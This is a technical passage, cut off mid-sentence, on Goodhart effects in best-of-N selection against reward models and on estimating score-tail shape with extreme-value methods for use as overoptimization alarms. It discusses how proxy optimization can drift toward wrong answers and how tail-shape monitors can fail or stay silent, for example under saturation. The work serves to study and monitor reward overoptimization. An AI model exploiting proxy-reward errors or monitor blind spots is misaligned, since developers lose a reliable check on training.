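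Developers can also choose the scale of the scores, which matters in training. Kwa and colleagues note that researchers who train agents on Atari video games clip each change in score to between −1 and 1, and that transforming a heavy-tailed reward can prevent catastrophic Goodhart. They also warn that clipping can distort the goal. For example, an agent that trades shares should care about rare, enormous gains and losses, but clipping its reward removes the incentive to do so. Transforming the scores also changes the tail index ξ without changing how the responses rank, so a better ξ does not show that the reward model has become more accurate.

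### Good responses or bad ones?

Even with the scale fixed, scores alone do not show whether the responses in the tail are correct. Suppose scores follow any continuous distribution and a response at quantile u is correct with probability Q(u), where Q is any curve with values between 0 and 1. Changing Q does not change the scores. Best-of-N is correct N/(N + 1) of the time if Q(u) = u, but only 1/(N + 1) of the time if Q(u) = 1 − u. At N = 9, those rates are 90% and 10%. Without further assumptions, even unlimited scores cannot show whether optimization helps.

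A heavy tail can come from the good responses. Suppose half of all responses are correct, and that a correct response scores above s with probability s^(−2) and an incorrect one with probability s^(−4), for s of at least 1. The scores as a whole have ξ = 0.5, which would set off a simple alarm. But a response that scores 10 is correct 98% of the time, and best-of-N accuracy approaches 100% as N grows. If the two groups swap distributions, the overall distribution stays the same, but a response that scores 10 is correct only 2% of the time, and best-of-N accuracy approaches zero.

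This weakens a proposal by Majka and El-Mhamdi, who write that the proxy's tail seems to determine whether Goodhart's law applies and suggest surveying which tasks have heavy tails. Such a survey would identify tasks with extreme scores, but each task would still need labels to show whether those scores go to good work. Gui and colleagues give the same reason why score spread failed as a predictor in their tests. When utility is either 0 or 1, the odds that a response with a given score is correct equal the overall odds multiplied by the ratio of that score's density among correct responses to its density among incorrect ones. The distribution of all scores together does not determine this ratio.

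### Scale beats shift

Light tails do not remove the problem. Suppose the error is Gaussian at every level of utility r, with mean zero, but its standard deviation σ(r) varies with r. The log-density of a score s, given utility r, is

−s²/(2σ(r)²) + s·r/σ(r)² − r²/(2σ(r)²) − log σ(r) + constant.

For large s, the first term outweighs the others, and it depends on utility only through σ(r). An extreme score therefore most likely comes from the utility level with the most variable errors, whether that level is good or bad. Gui and colleagues call this "scale beats shift". If a single level has the largest σ, average utility under best-of-N approaches that level as N grows. If σ is the same at every level, the first term does not distinguish between levels and the second favours the highest utility, which gives the earlier result for independent Gaussian errors.

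Suppose, for example, that the proxy's errors are proportional to utility, so that S = R(1 + ε), where S is the score, R is the true utility and ε is zero-mean Gaussian noise. If R ranges from −2 to 1, the errors vary most at R = −2, so best-of-N tends towards the worst responses as N grows. If R ranges from −1 to 1, the errors vary equally at both ends, and best-of-N tends towards the best responses because their mean score is higher.

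*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* excludes such cases by assuming that error and utility are independent. In the discussion below it, Kwa and Thomas explain that earlier work had already shown how optimizing for one goal can harm another. They wanted to show that optimization can fail even when error and utility are unrelated.

High pairwise accuracy doesn't rule out the problem either. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, a reward model whose errors varied most for bad responses ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet utility fell once N passed 32.

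### Competition between correct and incorrect responses

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses best-of-N on tasks with checkable answers by comparing the highest scores of correct and incorrect responses. If a fraction p of responses is correct, n draws contain about np correct responses and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. Selection succeeds when the highest score among the correct responses exceeds the highest among the incorrect ones.

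For small n, whether selection helps depends on the reward model's ordinary ranking ability. Let A be the probability that a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one. With two draws, selection succeeds if both are correct, or if only one is correct and it scores higher. The success rate is p² + 2p(1 − p)A, a change of p(1 − p)(2A − 1) from a single draw, so the second draw helps exactly when A exceeds one half. For large n, the result depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions. Combining the two conditions gives four phases, shown here with the Gaussian case, where correct responses' scores have mean μc and standard deviation σc, and incorrect responses' scores have mean μw and standard deviation σw.

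| Second draw | Tail that wins at large n | Typical course of accuracy | Gaussian condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Correct | Rises towards 1 | μc > μw, σc ≥ σw |
| Hurts | Correct | Falls, then recovers | μc < μw, σc > σw |
| Helps | Incorrect | Rises, then falls towards 0 | μc > μw, σc < σw |
| Hurts | Incorrect | Falls towards 0 | μc < μw, σc ≤ σw |

Both groups and the scores as a whole have ξ = 0 in every row, so even an error-free estimate of the tail index could not distinguish these four phases.

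Yano and colleagues also estimate when the third phase turns. The highest of n Gaussian scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Setting the two groups' highest scores equal gives

μc − μw = (σw − σc)·√(2 log n),

and solving for n gives

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.4, n* is about 23.

Suppose half of the responses are correct, with scores of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the incorrect responses have scores of mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4. A response that scores between 0.17 and 3.91 is more likely correct than not. About one response in 460 scores above that range, and those responses are more likely to be incorrect. A response that scores 5 is correct 22% of the time, and one that scores 6 only 5%. Accuracy under best-of-N rises from 50% to a peak of about 67% near N = 8, and is still about 65% at N = 23. By N = 256 selection no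 longer beats a random choice, and accuracy is below 40% at N = 1,000 and below 20% at N = 10,000.

n* is larger than the best budget but smaller than the number of draws at which incorrect responses overtake correct ones. The approximation puts a group's best score at n = 23 about 2.5 standard deviations above the group's mean. But 23 draws contain only 11 or 12 responses of each kind, and the best of those is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. The two groups' best scores become equal at around 200 draws. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order scale for the crossover rather than the exact optimum, though it agreed well with the best budget in their simulations.

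The formula is also very sensitive to its inputs. Changing the spread gap from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers n* to 7, and changing it to 0.3 raises n* to 259. An operator would need to know both standard deviations precisely, but usually has no labels to separate the groups.

Yano and colleagues try to do without labels by fitting a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores for each problem. They treat the component with the higher mean as the correct responses and stop sampling once n passes the estimated n*. This method uses scores alone to attribute the tail to correct or incorrect responses, but it relies on the assumption that correct responses score higher on average. In their data, incorrect responses had the higher average score in 11% of cases. The two components could also reflect something other than correctness, such as two styles of answer.

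Gui and colleagues show which group of responses, correct or incorrect, supplies the top-scoring response at large N when utility is either 0 or 1. If the two groups' scores have different kinds of tail, it is the group whose tail falls off more slowly. If the tails are of the same kind, it is the group with the larger scale. The higher average score of correct responses decides the outcome only when both kind and scale match. A reward model can therefore score correct answers higher on average and still pick wrong ones when N is large enough.

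### Defects too rare to see

The next difficulty applies with or without labels. A defect in the top fraction δ of scores matters only when the winner comes from that fraction, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N. The defect can therefore change V(N) by at most Nδ times the range of true utility. The probability that the winner comes from the top thousandth is 9.5% at N = 100, 63% at N = 1,000 and over 99% at N = 5,000. A defect stays hidden until N approaches 1/δ and then takes effect within about one order of magnitude.

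The same arithmetic applies to the monitor's sample. It takes about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one from the top thousandth, and a sample of any size can miss a defect higher in the tail. Suppose best-of-N improves steadily in a pool of 10,000 responses. A second reward model could match the first except in the top millionth, where every response is bad. For every N up to 10,000, the two would differ in expected utility by at most 1% of the utility range, but for N in the tens of millions the second would almost always select a bad response.

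Extreme value theory can help extrapolate scores beyond the sample, but it doesn't extrapolate Q. Engineers use the shape of moderately extreme floods to estimate the height of unrecorded ones. A score tail can support a similar extrapolation if the same process generates the higher scores. If the sample is missing a rare kind of response with its own heavy tail, the fitted shape describes only the common kind. Q can also collapse at a point where the score distribution continues smoothly.

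Scores are still useful for deciding which responses to label. An auditor could score 1,000 responses to each of 20 prompts and label only the highest-scoring response to each. With those 20 labels, the auditor can estimate average utility at N = 1,000 without assuming anything about the tails. Labeling all 20,000 responses would let the auditor estimate V(N) for every N up to 1,000.

### When a light score tail is good evidence

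Kwa and colleagues defend inferring light-tailed errors from light-tailed scores. They accept that errors could be heavy-tailed when scores are light-tailed, but only if utility is heavy-tailed too, which they consider unusual. The mathematics supports the inference in two cases. If utility R is never below some minimum r₀, the error S − R is never more than S − r₀, where S is the score. An error above t therefore requires a score above t + r₀, so the error's upper tail can be no heavier than the score's, even if error and utility are dependent. The same conclusion holds if utility has no minimum but is independent of the error. At least half of all responses have utility at or above the median m, so the chance of a score above t + m is at least half the chance of an error above t.

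The exceptions require large positive errors to coincide with extremely low utility, so that the two cancel. For example, a reward model might overrate some plans in proportion to the damage they would do, leaving them with ordinary scores. Optimizing for high scores would neither favor these plans nor screen them out.

A heavy-tailed score implies that utility, error or both are heavy-tailed. If utility is bounded, the error must be heavy-tailed, since a response with utility of at most 1 can score 50 only if its error is at least 49. If that error is also independent of utility and has a regular power-law tail, average utility under best-of-N eventually returns to its starting value as N grows. Under these conditions, scores alone would be enough to predict the eventual outcome, but not how large N must be before it becomes visible.

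The assumption of independence is the weak point in both directions. A light score tail shows that the error tail is light too, but the Gaussian example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.4 has only light tails and still ends with wrong answers. A light score tail also gives no reassurance if the developer has squashed the scores into a fixed range, because every distribution on a fixed range has a light tail.

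A modest number of labels is enough to test whether a reward model's errors are independent of correctness. If they are, correct and incorrect responses should have score distributions of the same shape and spread, with one shifted relative to the other. Yano and colleagues measured both groups for six reward models on three sets of responses. Correct responses had the higher mean in all 18 combinations, but incorrect responses had the larger variance in 16 of them, sometimes by a factor of three, which is hard to reconcile with independence. The larger variance does not prove that incorrect responses get the highest scores, because in 12 of the 18 combinations their scores had a longer tail on the low side, and best-of-N never selects from there.

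## How is tail shape estimated, and where does the tail begin?

To monitor tail shape, an operator must estimate the tail index ξ from the largest scores in a finite sample. The operator has to choose an estimation formula and decide how many of the largest scores to count as the tail. Either choice can change whether an alarm goes off.

### The estimators

We list the scores from largest to smallest as X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ. We treat the top k as the tail and use the next score, Xₖ₊₁, as the threshold.

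The best-known formula is the *Hill estimator*. If the tail follows a power law, the logarithm of a tail score divided by the threshold has an exponential distribution with mean ξ. The estimator is the average of those logarithms:

H = (1/k) × the sum of log(Xᵢ / Xₖ₊₁) for i from 1 to k.

None of the terms in the Hill estimator is negative, so its estimate of the index ξ can't be negative. The estimator is valid only when ξ is above zero, and the threshold must be positive.

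In 1989 Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan extended the idea to every value of ξ. Their *moment estimator* also uses M₂, the average of the squared logarithms:

ξ̂ = H + 1 − 1 / (2(1 − H²/M₂)).

For an exact power law, M₂ is close to 2H², so the last two terms cancel and leave the Hill estimate. If the logarithms are less spread out than under a power law, the formula subtracts more, and the estimate can be negative. The threshold still has to be positive.

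The *Pickands estimator* compares gaps between scores and needs no logarithms of the scores themselves:

ξ̂ = log₂[(Xₖ − X₂ₖ) / (X₂ₖ − X₄ₖ)].

In an exponential tail, the level rises by a fixed amount each time the number of scores above it halves, so the two gaps are about equal and the estimate is near zero. A wider upper gap gives a positive estimate. The formula works for any ξ, but its estimates are noisy because it uses only three of the scores.

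The remaining approach is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the exceedances y₁, …, yₖ. *Maximum likelihood* chooses the ξ and σ that maximize

−k log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × the sum of log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).

Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give the condition for its usual large-sample theory as ξ > −1/2. *Probability-weighted moments* avoid the numerical search. Let a₀ be the average exceedance, and let a₁ be the average after multiplying each exceedance by the share of the other exceedances that are larger. Then

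ξ̂ = 2 − a₀/(a₀ − 2a₁).

This requires ξ < 1, because the average exceedance is otherwise infinite, and the usual standard errors require ξ < 1/2.

### An arbitrary zero

Suppose a reward model gives ten responses the scores 6.0, 4.5, 3.6, 3.0, 2.4, 2.0, 1.6, 1.1, 0.5 and 0.2. With k = 5, the threshold is 2.0. The five larger scores are 3, 2.25, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2 times the threshold, and the logarithms of those ratios are 1.10, 0.81, 0.59, 0.41 and 0.18. Their average is 0.62, which would mean the tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite.

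Adding 10 to every score raises the threshold to 12, shrinks the ratios to 1.33, 1.21, 1.13, 1.08 and 1.03, and lowers the average logarithm to 0.14. Subtracting 1.9 from the original scores instead raises the estimate to 2.76, and a suitable shift can produce any positive estimate. Subtracting 2 makes the threshold zero, which leaves the estimate undefined.

| Estimator | Valid for | Original scores | Every score plus 10 |
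|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, k = 5 | ξ > 0 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Moment, k = 5 | any ξ | −0.77 | −0.65 |
| Pickands, k = 2 | any ξ | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Probability-weighted moments, k = 5 | ξ < 1 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Maximum likelihood, k = 5 | ξ > −1/2 | no solution | no solution |

Maximum likelihood fails here because the likelihood has no peak and keeps rising as the fitted upper end of the distribution moves down towards the largest score. The estimators also give different signs for ξ, which is unsurprising with five exceedances.

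The shift problem matters less for rainfall or insurance losses, where zero means no rain or no loss. A reward model trained on comparisons has no meaningful zero, because only the differences between its scores affect its predictions. A Hill estimate computed from its raw scores therefore depends partly on an arbitrary offset set during training.

In principle, a high enough threshold fixes this, because an added constant is negligible beside very large scores. But the error shrinks slowly as the threshold rises. If scores follow an exact power law with ξ = 0.5 and 10 is added to each, the Hill estimate averages about 0.31 from the top 1% of scores and 0.47 from the top 0.01%, however much data there is.

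The Pickands and generalized Pareto estimates depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. Offsets that differ between prompts still can. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so training doesn't determine the offset of one prompt's scores relative to another's. Pooling raw scores from many prompts can therefore produce a tail made up mostly of responses to prompts with high offsets.

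Tied scores are a smaller problem. Gui and colleagues scored 32 responses per prompt, and in the median combination of reward model and task, 73.2% of prompts had at least one tie. Ties between the fourth and fifth highest scores were less common, at 7.0% of prompts. The Pickands formula is undefined when two of its three scores are equal, and Belzile and Davison warn against using estimators based on log differences when data are rounded. A likelihood fit can handle rounding by treating each score as an interval.

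### The threshold dilemma

The generalized Pareto approximation improves as the threshold rises, but fewer scores remain to estimate from. A low threshold includes scores from the bulk of the distribution, whose shape may have little to do with the tail.

Belzile and Davison measured the first effect with samples so large that chance hardly mattered. They took absolute values from a Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom, whose true ξ is 0.17, and fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to a million exceedances at each threshold. The fitted ξ was 0.06 above the 80th percentile, 0.09 above the 90th, 0.11 above the 95th and 0.14 above the 99th. However, a sample of 2,000 scores has only 20 above the 99th percentile.

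The Hill estimator's average squared error is roughly ξ²/k plus the squared bias, which grows as k reaches further into the bulk. For one common class of power-law tails, the best k grows in proportion to n^(2/3), so the tail should contain more scores in a larger sample but a smaller share of them. The constant of proportionality depends on how quickly the distribution approaches its power law. Belzile and Davison find estimates of that speed far too noisy to be useful, and methods that assume a value for it tend to be more stable.

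They also doubt that a correct threshold exists. In most data the bulk passes gradually into the tail, so a selection method can at best give a reasonable compromise.

### Choosing by eye

A *Hill plot* shows the Hill estimate for every k. The analyst looks for a flat stretch and reads ξ from it, assuming that the tail follows a power law and that the estimate settles once k is small enough to exclude the bulk. The curve moves much like a random walk, so flat stretches can arise by chance and real ones can be hard to see.

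Kwa and colleagues used such plots on Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. With 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the estimate was about 0.20 at higher values but fluctuated at lower ones. With 16,000 texts written by a language model, the estimate never stabilized, so they found no evidence of a heavy tail. Adding a constant to all the model's scores would have changed the 0.20 estimate.

In 2019, Danielsson and co-authors replaced choosing k by eye with a rule that takes the largest k whose neighbours mostly give similar estimates. Belzile and Davison applied the rule to a record of summer rainfall in Padova. It kept 54 values when they gave it all the data and 20 when they restricted the search to the largest observations. The estimate hardly changed in this case, but the choice of k depended on data far from the tail.

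A *mean-excess plot* shows the average exceedance above each possible threshold v. Above a threshold u where the generalized Pareto distribution holds, that average is

(σ + ξ(v − u)) / (1 − ξ),

a straight line in v with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The line is flat for ξ = 0, rises with slope 1 for ξ = 0.5, and falls for negative ξ. The analyst sets the threshold where the plot becomes straight. This requires ξ < 1, and the right-hand end, which matters most, is the least reliable part because each point there averages only a few scores. An automated version fits a weighted line above each candidate threshold and keeps the one with the smallest error. For Padova it chose the lowest candidate, although the fitted line lay below every point above 40 mm.

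*Parameter-stability plots* rely on the same property. If the generalized Pareto distribution holds above u, it also holds above every higher threshold with the same ξ, so estimates of ξ plotted against the threshold should level off. The usual advice is to choose the lowest threshold whose estimate is consistent with those at higher thresholds. Estimates at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, which makes them look steadier than they are, and at high thresholds the error bars are wide enough to hide a real drift. The rule therefore tends to choose low thresholds, and it doesn't test whether the distribution fits.

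### Fixed rules

The simplest solution is to decide in advance where the tail begins. Hsu and colleagues, whose selection method estimates a tail shape for each prompt, use the top √N of N scores. They reason that a small tail makes the estimate somewhat less precise but keeps out the bulk of the distribution, and they mention the top 5% to 10% as an alternative. At N = 100, the square root gives 10 scores, the same as the top 10%. At N = 4,096, it gives 64, while the percentages give 205 to 410.

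A fixed percentage keeps the same share of the data at any sample size, so in theory its bias never disappears, however large the sample. The square-root rule avoids this but leaves very few scores in the tail at ordinary sample sizes. Belzile and Davison suggest at least 20 exceedances for any fit, and √N reaches 20 only at N = 400. Neither rule uses the score values, so applying either one means assuming that the tail begins at the same rank for every prompt and reward model.

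### Minimum distance

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman proposed a procedure that has become standard for power laws in networks. For each k, it computes the Hill estimate and the power law that estimate implies. It then measures the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution of the tail scores and that of the fitted power law, and selects the k with the smallest distance.

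Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, tested the minimum distance procedure on data that followed an exact power law throughout, where the best choice is to keep all the data. In large samples, the procedure discarded more than a quarter of the data about one time in four and more than half 8.4% of the time. The typical error of the resulting estimate was 33% above the achievable minimum with 100 observations and 37% above it with 10,000, so more data did not narrow the gap. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time missed it more than 8% of the time, because they were calculated as if the threshold were fixed rather than random.

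The procedure fails in the opposite way when the power law emerges gradually. It detects the change too late and includes too much of the bulk. In simulated networks, Drees and colleagues found an error 6.8% above the minimum for one set of parameters and 50% above it for another.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance causes part of the trouble. *Powerlaw* (2013), which describes a software package for these fits, points out that this distance is insensitive to differences at the ends of a distribution. The Anderson–Darling distance gives the ends more weight, but using it to choose where the tail begins can exclude so much data that too little remains for a good fit.

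A more basic problem for reward models is that the procedure assumes a power law and uses the Hill estimator. Its estimate of ξ therefore depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores and is positive whatever the shape of the tail.

### The double bootstrap

Danielsson and co-authors (2001) try to find the k that minimizes the average squared error directly. That error depends on the unknown ξ, so they replace it with the squared difference between the Hill estimate and a second estimate of ξ that has a different bias. The steps are:

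1. Draw many random resamples of size m₁, smaller than n, and find the k at which the average squared difference is smallest. Call it k₁.
2. Repeat with a smaller size, m₂ = m₁²/n, to get k₂.
3. Extrapolate to the full sample with k ≈ k₁²/k₂.

For a sample of n = 10,000 and resamples of m₁ = 1,000 and m₂ = 100, values of k₁ = 100 and k₂ = 22 would give k ≈ 455. Comparing the two resample sizes shows how the best k grows with sample size, so the analyst doesn't have to specify the growth rate.

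The method assumes a power-law tail that approaches its limit in a regular way. Small errors in k₂ carry through the division into the result, and the formula can return zero or a number larger than the sample. In Belzile and Davison's applications, the method kept 1,262 of 2,167 Danish fire losses but only 10 values from a long rainfall record in Fort Collins. It was also slow, taking more than two minutes for 1,000 exceedances.

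### Sequential tests

Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution above each of a series of increasing thresholds and compute an Anderson–Darling p-value for each fit. At each threshold, they average −log(1 − p) over all the thresholds so far. They reject every threshold up to and including the last one where this average is below the chosen error rate, and take the next threshold as the start of the tail. They ran this procedure automatically at hundreds of rainfall stations in the western United States.

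The stopping rule's guarantee requires independent p-values, but these tests reuse the same large observations at every step. The tests can also miss a poor fit when there is little data. In a pilot by Zhou, Anderson–Darling tests rejected none of the four fits, each based on 100 exceedances, but an apparent difference in ξ between two of them almost disappeared in a larger sample.

Rounding is a particular danger for reward scores stored at low precision. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, rounding the data changed how often this method chose the lowest threshold by around 57 percentage points on average, because the software compares the rounded data with unrounded simulated samples. Rounding the simulated samples too would fix this.

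### Newer automated methods

Silva Lomba and Fraga Alves (2019), in *L-moments for automatic threshold selection in extreme value analysis*, use L-moments, which are measures of shape built from weighted averages of the ordered data. For a generalized Pareto distribution, the L-moment versions of skewness (τ₃) and kurtosis (τ₄) always satisfy

τ₄ = τ₃(1 + 5τ₃)/(5 + τ₃).

The method computes both at each threshold and selects the threshold where they fall closest to this curve. It is quick, suits large batches, and did well on small samples in its authors' tests. But when there are few exceedances, the computed values can fall near the curve by chance, and Belzile and Davison found that the selected thresholds varied widely between samples.

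*Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) describes a method that chooses the threshold with the smallest average gap between fitted and observed quantiles. To measure that gap at each threshold, the method draws bootstrap samples of the exceedances and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to each. With 20 thresholds and 200 bootstrap samples at each, a single estimate requires 4,000 fits. TAILS, a 2025 modification by Collings and colleagues, gives more weight to the highest quantiles and therefore selects higher thresholds.

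Huet, Naveau and Sabourin (2026) fit a more flexible distribution and start the tail where its density becomes convex, as a generalized Pareto density is when ξ > −1/2. On the Padova data, this method put the threshold at zero, and the fit gave very different answers from different starting points. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, estimate ξ by finding the power law that best predicts the ratios of the top scores to the threshold. Their method includes the Hill estimator as a special case. It applies only when ξ is positive, and the analyst still has to find a range of k over which results are stable.

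### How the methods compare

Belzile and Davison drew samples of 2,000 from 16 distributions and used each method to choose a threshold between the 80th and 98th percentiles. They compared the error in the estimated 99.9th percentile with that of an oracle, which used the true value to choose the best threshold for each sample. Across the methods, the typical error was 1.6 to 2.0 times the oracle's for exponential data and 2.6 to 4.0 times for a power law with ξ = 0.5. The respective ratios were 1.7 and 2.7 for TAILS, and 1.8 and 3.3 for the method of Murphy, Tawn and Varty.

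Many methods most often chose the lowest threshold available, and larger samples barely changed most of their choices. A fixed threshold between the 80th and 90th percentiles would probably have worked about as well, since even the oracle usually chose between the 87th and 90th.

In a separate simulation of 21 mostly Hill-based methods, no method was best overall either. A variant of the minimum-distance method had the smallest errors when ξ was below 0.25, and a method that trims the Hill estimator did best when ξ was 0.5 or more. Several methods with small average errors occasionally failed badly on individual samples.

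The Padova record, with 3,311 rainfall totals, shows what this means for one data set.

| Selection method | Estimator | Exceedances | Estimated ξ | 100-year rainfall (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated mean-excess plot | Maximum likelihood | 663 | 0.08 | 109.5 |
| Murphy, Tawn and Varty | Maximum likelihood | 663 | 0.08 | 109.5 |
| TAILS | Maximum likelihood | 332 | 0.12 | 114.8 |
| L-moments | Maximum likelihood | 83 | 0.21 | 122.2 |
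| Double bootstrap | Hill | 28 | 0.24 | 118.1 |
| Minimum distance | Hill | 167 | 0.32 | 146.0 |

Across these six analyses, the largest estimate of ξ is four times the smallest, but the largest estimate of 100-year rainfall is only a third above the smallest. Extreme-value statisticians usually want a quantity like 100-year rainfall, and Belzile and Davison advise against concentrating on ξ itself. A tail-shape alarm has to concentrate on ξ. If it went off at ξ = 0.2, three of the six analyses would trigger it.

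### Which methods can run unattended?

An alarm needs a method that always returns a usable answer without anyone looking at a plot. That rules out the visual methods in their original form. It also rules out some automatic ones. In the simulations, Wadsworth's stability test failed on 33% of samples, and Drees and Kaufmann's method failed on about 80%. The double bootstrap is too slow for frequent checks and needs someone to catch impossible values of k.

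The minimum distance method is automatic, but it would always give a positive index on reward scores. The quantile method of Murphy, Tawn and Varty, TAILS and the L-moment method are better candidates because they allow negative ξ and are unaffected by adding a constant to every score. The sequential tests would also be candidates if they were corrected for rounding.

Even so, choosing a new threshold at every check makes monitoring harder, because a rise in the estimate may come from a change in the tail or only from a change in the threshold. A fixed percentile avoids that ambiguity and, when combined with probability-weighted moments, needs no numerical search that could fail. Zhou fixed the 95th percentile in advance and then repeated the estimate at the 96th to the 99th. An operator can likewise check a few nearby percentiles and distrust any estimate that depends on which one is used.

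## What do the estimates mean when scores are bounded or light-tailed?

A clearly positive estimate of ξ is the easiest to interpret, but reward scores seldom produce one. Many scores have a ceiling, for example because a sigmoid function turns the reward model's raw output into a probability, a grader marks responses from 1 to 10 against a rubric, or the developer clips extreme values. Others have no ceiling, but their frequency falls quickly as the score rises. Scores with a ceiling usually belong to the Weibull domain, and most of the others belong to the Gumbel domain.

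### Scores with a ceiling

In the Weibull domain, the chance that a score lands within a small distance y of the ceiling shrinks like y^α for some positive α, and ξ = −1/α. The index ξ describes how closely scores cluster below the ceiling. With ξ = −0.5, halving y leaves a quarter of the responses that were within the original distance. With ξ = −1 it leaves half, as for a uniform distribution, and with ξ = −2 it leaves 71%.

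Scores with a ceiling can have ξ = 0 rather than a negative index, because a distribution with ξ = 0 can have either a finite or an infinite upper end (Henriques-Rodrigues, Caeiro and Gomes, 2023, *Improvements in the estimation of the Weibull tail coefficient*). For example, if a reward model's raw outputs are normally distributed and a sigmoid maps them to values below 1, the chance of a score within y of 1 shrinks faster than any power of y as y approaches 0, so ξ = 0. Rubric grades fit none of the three domains, because a fixed share of responses receives exactly the top grade, which leaves no smooth tail.

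If the ceiling is unknown, a generalized Pareto fit with a negative tail index ξ implies one at u − σ/ξ, where u is the threshold and σ is the fitted scale. This equals u plus (1 + 1/|ξ|) times the average exceedance over the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90 and an average exceedance of 0.02, the implied ceiling is 0.96 for ξ = −0.5, 1.00 for ξ = −0.25 and 1.12 for ξ = −0.1. When ξ is only slightly negative, a small error in it therefore changes the implied ceiling a lot. If the true ceiling is 1, a fitted ceiling of 1.12 is a sign of a poor fit.

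### The gap below a known maximum

The ordinary Hill estimator does not work for bounded scores. The ratios between scores approach 1 near the ceiling, so the estimate falls towards zero but stays positive, whatever the true index is. For uniform scores between 0 and 1, the top 5% give a Hill estimate of about 0.026, but the true index is −1.

Hsu and colleagues avoid this by measuring the gap below a known maximum. They rescale the scores so that the maximum is 1, write U = 1 − r for the gap of a response with score r, and assume that

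P(U ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ).

Under this assumption 1/U has a power-law tail with index κ, so the Hill formula applies to 1/U. With the scores sorted from largest to smallest, it becomes

κ̂ = (1/K) × the sum of log[(1 − r_(K+1)) / (1 − r_i)] for i from 1 to K.

The generalized Pareto distribution shows how κ relates to ξ. When ξ is negative, the largest possible exceedance is y* = −σ/ξ. An exceedance of y leaves a gap g = y* − y, and

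1 + ξy/σ = 1 − y/y* = g/y*.

The chance that an exceedance is larger than y, which is the chance that the gap is smaller than g, is therefore (g/y*)^(−1/ξ). The exponent in the assumption above is 1/κ, so κ = −ξ.

The table applies the formula to the whole range of scores, as Hsu and colleagues do in their analysis.

| κ | ξ | Average score | Responses within 0.1 of the maximum | Responses within 0.01 |
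|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.17 | 0.001% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.33 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | −2 | 0.67 | 32% | 10% |
| 5 | −5 | 0.83 | 63% | 40% |

Hsu and colleagues call the tail heavy when κ is large and light when κ is small, which reverses the standard ordering. A large κ means a very negative ξ, which is further from the power-law class, while a κ near zero approaches the exponential class. In their "heavy tail", the best responses have almost equal scores, whereas in a power-law tail the best response may score far above the next.

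The theorems about heavy-tailed errors therefore give no reason to think a large κ is dangerous. Hsu and colleagues argue separately from an upper bound on how far selection falls short of the best achievable utility. The bound balances the gain in average proxy score against a penalty for moving away from the original distribution. When κ is large, the penalty for weighting responses exponentially by score grows without limit as selection becomes more aggressive, but the penalty for weighting them linearly does not, so Hsu and colleagues favour linear weights. Experiments are needed to tell whether this rule picks better responses.

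Knowing the ceiling makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of κ̂ is about κ/√K, compared with about (1 + ξ)/√K for a maximum-likelihood fit that must also estimate the ceiling. At ξ = −0.25, knowing the ceiling cuts the standard error to a third. But a wrong ceiling biases the estimate. For the top 5% of uniform scores, κ̂ averages 1 with the correct ceiling of 1, 0.64 with a ceiling of 1.01 and 0.19 with a ceiling of 1.1. Using the largest observed score as the ceiling makes that score's gap zero and the estimate infinite. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural maximum score to use instead. The formula also gives a positive κ̂ for any set of distinct scores below the assumed ceiling, so it can't be used to check whether the scores have a ceiling.

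### Saturation

Scores are saturated when many responses score close to the maximum. Maximum likelihood then tends to give an index ξ of about −1, however severe the saturation is. The generalized Pareto density falls towards its upper end when ξ is between −1 and 0, is flat when ξ is −1, and rises to infinity when ξ is below −1. With ξ below −1, the likelihood grows without limit as the upper end approaches the largest score, so fitting routines have to stop at −1. Among the densities they can still choose, the flat one puts the most probability near the upper end, so saturated scores move the estimate towards −1.

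Zhou makes a version of this argument for scores that have a positive probability of equalling the ceiling. As the threshold approaches the ceiling, the fitted index tends to −1. Crowding just below the ceiling has the same effect, which Zhou observed in scores from a toxicity classifier. A fitted value of −1 may therefore result from the limit on the scores and provide little information about the tail.

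Maximum-likelihood estimates of the tail shape stop at −1, but other estimators can go lower. Suppose half of the exceedances equal the ceiling and the rest are uniform below it. Probability-weighted moments then give −2.5 if tied scores are ranked in arbitrary order. An operator who compared this with the maximum-likelihood estimate might mistake the change of estimator for a change in the tail.

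Saturation is a particular problem for an alarm that goes off when ξ rises. If optimization pushes many responses close to the maximum score, the estimate of ξ falls, and the alarm becomes less likely to go off as the reward model loses its ability to tell those responses apart.

### What a logit transform changes

The logit transform, log(s/(1 − s)), reverses a sigmoid. It keeps the ranking of the responses but stretches the region near the ceiling. If the chance of a score within y of 1 behaves like y^(1/κ) for small y, the chance that the logit exceeds t behaves like e^(−t/κ) for large t. This tail is exponential, so ξ is zero after the transform for every value of κ. For example, uniform scores, with ξ = −1, become logits with a logistic distribution and ξ = 0.

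The information about crowding moves from the shape of the tail to its scale. For a score r and a threshold v,

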